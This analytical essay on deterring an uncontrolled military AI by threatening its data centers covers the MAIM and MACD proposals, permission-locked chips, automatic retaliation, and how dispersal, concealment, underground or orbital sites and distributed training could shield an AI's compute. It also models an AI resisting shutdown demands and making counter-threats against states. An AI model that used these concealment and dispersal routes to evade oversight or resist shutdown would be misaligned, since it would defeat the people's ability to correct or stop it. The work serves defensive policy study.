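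RAND designed the exercise to find out what officials would want to have ready, so it provides little evidence about whether a threat could have worked. The AI never communicated, so participants could not bargain with it. They did ask for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

In the port example, a believable counter-threat raises the harm the states would suffer if they carried out a strike. If it doubles the maximum harm from 100 to 200, the states' threat fails even though they still have all their missiles. But the AI faces some of the same problems as the states. If it blacked out a region where it had data centers, they would have to run on batteries and diesel. It would have to show that it could do the damage while leaving enough intact to threaten. It would also have to persuade the states that it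 would leave the water supply alone if they left its data centers alone. The AI in RAND's exercise attacked before making any demand, which wasted much of that leverage.

In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. Manual controls and backup systems would reduce what an AI could threaten, just as copies of its weights reduce what states can threaten. They would also protect states regardless of the AI's goals, so states could prepare them without knowing what it wanted.

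### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two proposals explain in detail how states could threaten compute, but both concern threats against other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the project would give the rival lasting dominance. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes, extend to physical strikes on compute and the energy infrastructure needed for training.

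The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, the states instead act before the rival's project succeeds. It is mostly deterrence by denial, and if the threat fails, the states follow with disabling sabotage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that states couldn't say clearly which developments would trigger an attack, or detect those developments in time. Hendrycks had suggested, as an example of a red line, thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. By then a rival might have very little time to respond. Before that point, AI developers could automate their work gradually and never take a step large enough to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough.

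The proposal's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay AI projects. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them. States might therefore threaten things unrelated to AI, which would be punishment and more likely to escalate.

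Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They add that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without giving an exact threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the US grid. This is fairly weak evidence that vague red lines deter, since rivals have other reasons to leave the grid alone, and a blackout is much easier to notice than a research project.

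The argument that much of the danger comes from the race itself is more convincing. States would have reasons to sabotage each other with or without a deterrence doctrine, and agreeing on steps of escalation might at least give them chances to stop.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a threatened state has little reason to stop its AI project, because it would lose the project by stopping, just as it would in a sabotage attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still push a rival toward safer methods and force it to spend more on protection. That answer depends on asking the rival to change its project rather than abandon it.

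### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for developing superintelligence safely, would use a treaty to make the compute of the United States and China vulnerable. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how the plan's central threat, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), would work. From about 2030, both countries would pause progress in AI software but keep adding chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada.

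Under Plan A, American chips would keep running only if they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. If one side detected a violation, it would withhold its messages and destroy the other's data centers. It would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise soon replace the lost machines. The plan would therefore put the factories and robots in special zones that the other side could easily destroy.

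Forethought, a research organization, worries about how fast events would move if the agreement broke down. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. Self-improvement would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²) by 2033 and roughly 600 times faster (5⁴) by 2040. Improvement that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

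If detection took several days, the violator might already have copied its weights elsewhere, secretly disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism and flown in troops to defend the data centers. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centers, but a third power would complicate this. If some of Europe's data centers were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy part of Europe's compute.

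Forethought's main worry is that neither side would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, and it would do the same here, but this agreement depends on one side attacking if the other cheats. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own data centers and join the race.

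The destruction would also weaken China relative to the United States. In 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but its store of chips from before the agreement, which MACD wouldn't threaten, would be only a tenth the size of America's. By then the factories and robots at risk would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

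### What changes when the adversary is an AI

Detection becomes easier in one respect, because states can see drones seizing a port without inspecting a laboratory. They still have to establish that the AI acted for itself, which RAND's participants found hard even after people had died.

Rehman's objection applies here almost unchanged. If the states demanded that the AI shut itself down, it could lose as much by obeying as it would from a strike. If they demanded only that it leave the port alone, it would have a reason to comply, because it could keep its data centers. This is a reason to use the threat to deter particular acts rather than to demand that the AI disarm completely.

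China and the United States might be more willing to carry out the threat because the AI would endanger both. China would worry less about falling behind the United States if a shared enemy was using the compute. But each country would still prefer that the other destroy its data centers. Suppose a country that destroys its own data centers loses 40 but makes both countries safer by 30. If both do it, each gains 60 − 40 = 20. If only one does, it loses 10 overall and the other gains 30. Each country therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does, and the AI could encourage them to wait by attacking only one of them.

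An uncontrolled AI also wouldn't sign a treaty or agree to move to Mongolia, so its vulnerability would have to exist before it stopped obeying orders. If states had already made their chips depend on foreign permission because they distrusted each other, an AI that took over those chips would depend on that permission too. A state could then stop the AI's chips by withholding permission, even if the government that built the AI had lost all influence over it.

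### Making the threat cheaper to carry out

Armed forces could run their AI in data centers without civilian customers, as they already do for some secret work. A strike on such a center would disrupt fewer hospitals and banks, and it would be easier to justify legally. The First Additional Protocol also requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. But an AI that took over a military site might gain its guards, generators and private communications, and the government couldn't cut it off by asking a cloud company to do it. The AI would also have a reason to copy itself to civilian data centers, because states would be more reluctant to bomb them.

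Building data centers in remote places, as MAIM proposes, would reduce deaths from a strike but wouldn't help customers who lost service. A remote site that lowered the maximum cost of a strike from 100 to 50 would greatly strengthen the threat in the port example. But a site that was too easy to destroy could invite a strike on an AI that was behaving as it should. If the treaty kept troops away from the site, there might be nobody nearby to retake it from the AI's drones. The country that provided the land could also become a battlefield in a war between larger powers.

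Chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a permission message would let states carry out the threat without explosions and reverse the decision later. If a chip needs one message a day, an AI can continue for up to a day after the states withdraw permission. Requiring a message every hour would stop it sooner but cause more accidental stops. If one message in 10,000 failed to arrive, a chip on hourly permission would stop by accident about 0.9 times a year, compared with once in 27 years on daily permission. The chips could be set to stop only after two missed messages in a row, but a cut cable would block both.

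A permission system would also be a valuable target. Anyone who stole the keys could keep the AI's chips running. An AI that blocked the permission messages could shut down everyone else's chips, which would give it a powerful counter-threat. Older chips would also remain in use. Even if every chip installed from the start of 2027 had such a lock, most of the roughly 48 million H100-equivalents already operating would still lack one at the end of that year.

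Forethought's possible answer to the problem of willingness is automatic retaliation. Very reliable AI systems would bomb data centers when they detected a violation, without human approval. This could raise c close to 1, but false alarms would raise r. If the system had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a year would be:

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

If c were 1 and L were 100, the left side of the condition would be (1 − 0.31) × 100 = 69, well above the expected gain of 30. The threat would deter the AI, but the states would bomb data centers by mistake about once every three years. Under Plan A, a mistake could destroy most of their economies.

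People sometimes catch such errors. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system would remove that check and give another AI the authority to bomb. A hostile AI might trigger it by faking a violation at the data centers the states need for their own defense.

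States could limit the damage by automating only actions they can undo, such as withholding permission messages or opening a circuit breaker, and leaving the decision to launch missiles to people. The AI would then face an almost certain shutdown followed by a less certain missile strike, and in a false alarm the states would usually lose a few hours of service.

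## How far would dispersal, concealment and hardening protect the AI?

An AI that stored copies of its weights at many sites could make it almost certain that at least one survives. Protecting the compute it needed for a large war would be much harder. A data center big enough to matter in such a war is difficult to hide, and splitting it into smaller ones makes it less efficient and harder to supply.

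### Saving a copy and saving compute

Suppose an AI divides its compute equally among n sites, each with a full copy of the weights. An attack destroys each site with probability d, and the fate of one site doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − dⁿ

If each site independently has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent with 10 sites and 99.5 percent with 50. But the AI can expect to keep only 10 percent of its compute in either case. Spreading the same machines over more sites makes the loss more predictable but doesn't reduce the average loss.

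That predictability can hurt an AI that needs a lot of compute:

| Number of sites | Chance that at least one copy survives | Chance that at least 5% of compute survives | Chance that at least 20% of compute survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 89% | 2% |

If an AI splits its compute evenly across 50 sites and its operation takes 20 percent of that compute, ten sites must survive an attack. If each site has a 10 percent chance of surviving, the AI can expect to keep only five. It would have a better chance with five large sites at the same odds, because only one would need to survive. Many small sites suit an AI that wants to save a copy of itself or run a small operation.

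The calculation changes if the attackers run short of weapons. Suppose the states have 30 missiles, and each has a 54 percent chance of destroying the site it hits. If they aim three at each of 10 sites, the chance of destroying each site is about 0.9 (1 − 0.46³), as in the example. If there are 50 sites, the states can hit only 30 of them, once each. They would destroy about 16, leaving the AI with 68 percent of its compute. Dispersal therefore protects compute mainly by giving the attackers more targets than they can hit, which is harder to do if they have cheap drones.

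### Losses that reach every site

Real sites don't fail independently. Amazon designed its Gulf zones to fail separately, but Iran's drones damaged several in one region. An AI's sites might share a power grid, a gas pipeline, a fiber route or a pump supplier. Identical software would expose all of them to the same cyberattack. States that obtained a list of the sites could also attack them all at once.

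Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an event that disables every site. To keep each site's overall chance of loss at 0.9, the separate attacks must now succeed with probability 0.875, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9. The chance that at least one site survives becomes:

0.8 × (1 − 0.875ⁿ)

That is 59 percent for 10 sites and 80 percent for 50, and adding more sites can't raise it above 80 percent. An AI in this position would gain more from putting a few sites on separate grids, with different software, than from building another hundred of the same kind.

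Many failures that hit many sites at once threaten the AI's computing power more than the copies of its weights. Servers stop when the grid is down and the backup diesel has run out, but the weights stay on the drives. A trillion-parameter model fits on one drive, which needs no electricity in storage. States could hardly expect to destroy every such copy, but a stored copy can't do anything until it has machines to run on.

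### Training across distant sites

Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because, in each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change, and combine their results before starting the next step. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a range of about 3 meters for copper cables between racks and roughly 50 meters for optical cables. Over a home internet connection with a typical upload speed, training a model with 671 billion parameters in the usual way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

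A rich developer can build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process and the sites need less than a quarter of a second to exchange results, so the run takes at most 5 percent longer than it would at a single site. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

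Companies have tested dispersal on a smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed it had achieved at one site.

An AI that used such a network would lose little efficiency, but states could interrupt its training by cutting the fiber, without attacking any data center. Thousands of kilometers of cable would be very difficult to guard. Epoch AI sees the links as adding points of failure and expects companies to prefer large campuses wherever they can get enough power. Companies are already planning bigger campuses. The Modern War Institute article mentions an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9-gigawatt power station. An AI that took over the infrastructure that companies were building would therefore start with much of its compute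 in a few conspicuous places.

Sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This reduces the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests a factor of six at 10,000 sites.

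A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program collects parts of the model from whichever sites are ready, merges them and sends the result back. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centers can often provide that speed. In tests with artificial failures, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out, and the groups rejoined later.

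*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated training run on 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed about once a year, which meant one failure every 26 seconds across the whole run. With the chips divided into eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that reorganized itself around each failure. The resulting models performed about equally well.

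These failures were random, and the chips later returned to service. A missile would permanently destroy a whole site, and an attack might destroy several sites at once. The experiments also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about models a hundred times larger. But the method would help an AI recover from a strike, because it can combine old and new chips and add spare machines at any location.

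Other groups have trained larger models over the internet. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described DiLoCoX, whose developers said it could train a 107-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabit per second. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on machines that volunteers contributed. Participants could join and leave freely, but each needed at least eight advanced GPUs. They compressed the updates more than 146-fold before sending them. The model's test scores were broadly similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

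In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs distributed over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that it would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

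A military AI that controlled several dozen medium-sized data centers could probably connect them for training using the methods of 2026, with a tolerable loss of efficiency and without relying on volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that big central clusters have been attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners. States making threats have relied on the same two features, which become less useful as distributed training improves.

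### Running many separate copies

Inference is much easier to disperse than training, because two copies answering different requests don't need to exchange anything. A copy of a trillion-parameter model needs one to three servers with fast links between them, and another copy can be on a different continent. The distance hardly slows copies that work together to revise a battle plan every few minutes, because a signal travels 4,800 kilometers of fiber in about 24 milliseconds.

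Some kinds of training also consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Scattered machines can produce the attempts and send them to a central site. In one such run, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines or groups of machines took part, and producing attempts used four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. An AI could therefore disperse most of the work and keep only a smaller cluster for adjusting the weights.

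An AI that dispersed its servers would still have to supply every site. Suppose one server in ten fails permanently each year. A site with 1,000 servers needs about 120 spares for a 99 percent chance of replacing every failure that year, while a site with ten servers needs four. Dividing the 1,000 servers among 100 such sites therefore raises the number of spares from about 120 to 400, and each site also needs its own generators, pumps and technicians. The AI could share spares between sites, but that would mean more deliveries for the states to intercept or follow.

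### What outsiders can observe

A data center gives itself away through its construction, electricity use, waste heat and purchases. Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have tried to work out how small a site must be before these signs stop helping. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings in satellite images:

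| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Can satellites distinguish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Units like those on many ordinary commercial buildings | Hardly ever |

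The largest of these sites needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters, but a row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The smallest site fits in a 12-meter container. One image classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure depends on that single small test, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

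Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, by one estimate, and many cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have a similarly steady demand. An AI with its own power supply might not appear in a utility's records at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. But a reactor needs its own fuel, specialists and cooling, and would attract at least as much attention as the data center.

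The methods available for finding the AI also depend on who controls the land. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace, and investigators need a utility's cooperation to read its records. If the AI were hiding on the territory of a willing government, that government could use all of these methods and send inspectors. If the AI held the territory itself, outsiders would have to rely mainly on satellites, intercepted communications and people who escaped or defected.

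Chip sales limit how much compute could be hidden. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of the larger size would be difficult to hide.

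A hidden site at the lower end of that range could be very useful to an AI. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 chips, 10,000 chips could run about 600 copies, which might be enough to direct a modest military operation. But the AI would need nearly 150 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each to match Colossus 2.

Hiding 148 sites is much harder than hiding one, so dispersal conflicts with concealment when an AI wants a lot of compute. If each site has a 2 percent chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that all 148 remain secret that year is 0.98¹⁴⁸, or about 5 percent. Losing one site would do the AI little harm, unless its delivery records or network connections led investigators to the others.

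Detection will probably get harder as chips become more energy-efficient. Computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 could hold about 105,000 in 2031, without giving off more waste heat for satellites to detect.

Tracking chips is a more promising way to find small sites than looking for buildings. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen is close to the minimum needed to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. They would find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers, power monitoring and inspections.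 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other specialized parts could help, but that well-hidden sites with good security would probably escape many of these methods. States would have to start tracking before an AI escaped control, because they can't easily reconstruct years of sales afterward.

Unlike a secret research laboratory, a hidden copy of a military AI has to send orders to drones and receive reports from them. Even if the messages are short, a pattern of traffic before each attack could show investigators where to look. A site that stopped communicating would be safer, but it could not contribute to the war.

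### Under the sea

Underwater data centers show how hiding a site can make it harder to run. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, partly because the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen and had no workers inside to jostle the equipment. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A partly submerged data center off Shanghai began operating in May 2026 and was using 2.3 megawatts that month.

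Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a large model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They found that cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts the hardware would need and that seawater could cool it. The main obstacle was maintenance. Large training runs need people to reseat connectors, clean optical parts and swap failed links, and nobody can do this in a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spare connections instead, but this would take a lot of money and time.

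Satellites would probably not detect the heat from running underwater capsules except in calm, shallow water. Building the capsules would be far more visible, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and others can usually track those ships. The capsules could also be sabotaged, as the Nord Stream gas pipelines were with explosives in 2022. The researchers judge underwater sites less likely than underground ones or disguised ordinary buildings.

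### Burying and defending a site

Some commercial data centers are already underground. Lefdal in Norway occupies a former mine and uses cold seawater from a fjord for cooling. Rock protects servers from drones and most missiles, but a buried data center still needs electricity, fiber and a way to get rid of heat. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. The pipes, pumps and tunnel entrances have to reach the surface, where the rock doesn't protect them.

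States could therefore stop a buried data center without reaching its chips, by destroying its water intake or substation, or by collapsing its entrances so that no fuel or spare parts could get in. The AI would keep its weights and most of its hardware, so it could resume work after repairing the damage. States would be threatening a smaller loss than if they threatened to destroy the site, but they could still let the AI reopen it if the AI complied.

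A site's own power plant makes it independent of the grid but adds a large target on the surface. Gas turbines need a pipeline and an exhaust. Underground batteries or diesel can cover an interruption, but not months of operation at 100 megawatts.

Air defense can protect facilities that stay above ground, but it can be expensive. Suppose the defenses shoot down 90 percent of attacking drones and one hit disables the site. The chance that at least one of n drones gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90 percent with 22 drones. At $50,000 each, those drones would cost $1.1 million, while shooting down 20 of them with Patriot missiles at about $4 million each would cost $80 million. Ukraine has cut such costs considerably with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, and an AI could do the same.

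Dispersal makes air defense more expensive. An AI with ten good air defense batteries could protect ten sites. If it spread its compute over 50 sites, it would have to leave 40 undefended or build 40 more batteries. The batteries would also show which buildings mattered, so the AI would have to choose whether to defend or hide each site.

### Data centers in orbit

Companies have begun to test satellites as data centers. Satellites in some orbits get constant sunlight, and their noise doesn't disturb anyone. The American company Starcloud put a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Google planned to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027.

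Cooling is a major difficulty because a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation. A flat radiator at 27 degrees Celsius gives off about 800 watts per square meter, counting both sides and ignoring the heat it absorbs from the sun and Earth. A 20-kilowatt server would need about 25 square meters of radiator and some 60 square meters of solar panels. Matching the power of Colossus 2 would take roughly 1.5 square kilometers of radiators and nearly 4 square kilometers of solar panels.

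An AI running on satellites would be dispersed but not concealed, because radar and telescopes can track large satellites and their orbits are predictable. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one or more of their own satellites in missile tests. But destroying thousands would take far more missiles than any country is known to have, and the debris would endanger everyone else's satellites. Jamming the links to the ground or attacking the ground stations would be easier.

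Satellites are also vulnerable to nuclear explosions in space. An American test in 1962, Starfish Prime, created a belt of radiation that disabled several satellites over the following months. A similar explosion could damage a large part of an AI's fleet at once, along with satellites that people depend on.

It would be more practical to threaten the AI's ability to replace its satellites. Satellites in low orbits often last about five years, and nobody routinely repairs them, so an AI that moved its compute into space would need regular launches from a small number of sites. States could no longer target some data centers on the ground, but they could threaten the launch pads.

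### Do attacks drive programs into hiding?

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the attack closed the easiest route to plutonium but also led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons program, based on enriching uranium, where none had existed before.

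Iraq spread its nuclear program over many sites, and foreign intelligence agencies missed much of it. The Gulf War Air Power Survey reported that the coalition had two nuclear targets on its list when the air war began in 1991. UN inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Still, Iraq hadn't built a bomb in the ten years since the strike on its Osirak reactor. Its new route to a bomb was slower and more difficult, partly because Iraq was trying to keep it secret.

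States don't always respond to an attack by rebuilding in secret. In 2007, Israel found and destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria, even though Syria had disguised the building. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria depended on North Korean help and had a civil war a few years later, so its inaction may be weak evidence of what a more capable actor would do.

Iran built a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow under roughly 80 to 90 meters of rock before anyone had bombed its enrichment plants. Western intelligence agencies discovered it during construction, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it in 2009. Its depth still protected it from nearly every conventional weapon. On June 22, 2025, American bombers dropped twelve 13,600-kilogram bombs, of a type that no other country has, on the plant. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that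 the centrifuges, which are very sensitive to vibration, had stopped working.

The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years. But before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and could have moved it in a few vehicles. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. Satellite images also showed continued construction at a deeper site near Natanz.

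Iran's uranium was like a copy of an AI's weights, because it was easy to move and hide. Its centrifuge plants were more like large data centers, because they took years to build and American intelligence could find them. The comparison probably understates the problem with an AI, since weights, unlike uranium, can be copied to thousands of places. But Iran could leave its uranium in a tunnel for years, while a military AI has to run on computers to fight.

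Iraq's experience also shows that a successful strike can leave the attacker knowing less. States that watched an AI's main campus could measure its power use and see new buildings going up. If they destroyed the campus, the AI would have a strong reason to hide its next machines. The replacement might be smaller and less efficient, but it would be harder to threaten.

The threat alone might lead an AI to start dispersing. The states making the threat would notice some of the construction and chip purchases, but couldn't easily tell whether the AI feared an unprovoked attack or was preparing to start a war, because it would take the same precautions in both cases. The states would then have a reason to strike while most of its compute was still at known sites, and the AI would have a reason to disperse faster.

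Schelling and other Cold War strategists argued that both sides were safer if neither could disarm the other in a surprise attack. By that reasoning, states might do better to tolerate an AI's backup copies, which they couldn't reliably destroy, and threaten to respond only if it hid or hardened large amounts of compute. The AI would keep some protection if the states broke their promises, and the states could still see the data centers they were threatening.

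## What is left of the threat when the AI no longer needs people?

If AI systems and their machines could maintain and reproduce themselves, people could no longer stop a military AI by refusing to work for it. They could still threaten to bomb its mines, chip factories and power plants, and this would have some deterrent effect until the AI could rebuild faster than they could destroy. The years before that point may be the most dangerous, because each side could gain by acting before the balance changed.

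### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their supporting equipment that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The equipment includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry.

The definition covers both what AI can do and what people have installed. In the post, from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines AI that could run power plants through robots but has never done so, because people still do that work. If everyone died, the AI might not build the robots in time to save the grid.

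In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she describes three thresholds, which depend on how much an industry would produce without people. At adequacy, machines alone could produce at least a little. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work. At parity, removing the AI would cut output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, much as a human partner no longer helps a computer win at chess.

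She applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production (chips, fabs, their suppliers and power plants). The following figures for AI production are invented. Output is 100 when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI | Loss if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 | 95% |
| Parity | 30 | 25 | 70% |
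| Supremacy | 105 | 5 | None |

An AI at adequacy could survive without people but would lose nearly all of its new production, so it would have a strong reason to keep them working. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about industry in space. It describes an AI's dependence on resources that people control as "neither binary nor permanent", and predicts that an AI would benefit from trade with Earth for most of the time it takes to build its own industry.

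Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within about five years. AI systems would then learn physical skills from much less data, and automating production would mainly mean making enough robots and having AI run them. She expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by the time AI production reaches supremacy. States might then still have missiles aimed at an AI's fabs but need other AI systems to launch them.

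### Why the forecasts differ by decades

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee thinks the chance of one within twenty years is less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about robots and the knowledge needed to use them.

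Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives some evidence for Cotra's view that software limits robots more than their hands do. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch, so a skilled controller can evidently do a lot with a crude hand. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines the robots use, for example with bigger knobs.

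His objection about repairs is harder to answer. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, which means it saves about $5,000 a week. In an example of Lee's, a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week. If each repair cost $6,000, the robot would never pay for itself. An AI fighting for survival might accept that loss, but companies wouldn't build millions of money-losing robots for it beforehand.

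Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Cotra answers that if production of capable robots were doubling every year, it would be sensible to expect that to continue. If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026, the high end of the early forecasts, and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036. That fits Cotra's ten years only if the robots of 2026 count as the start of the trend, and nobody knows how many robots an AI would need.

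Cotra expects the shortage of chips to push companies into training AI on fab workers' unwritten knowledge. Lee suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for when something breaks.

Chipmakers began moving toward that kind of work in 2026. Samsung set up a team to develop robots for its fabs, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the team to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. According to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, the three companies are reportedly agreeing on charging standards for mobile robots to prepare for fabs without people.

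The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid in its fabs from early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). It already uses the four-legged Spot robot, and two Spots in Singapore have made more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026 and completed 99 percent of their missions, according to 최's *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (2026). The Spots patrol the equipment beneath the factory floor to read gauges and check temperatures, which is much easier than repairing a lithography machine. These projects support Cotra's view that companies want to automate this work, but they don't yet show that robots can do it.

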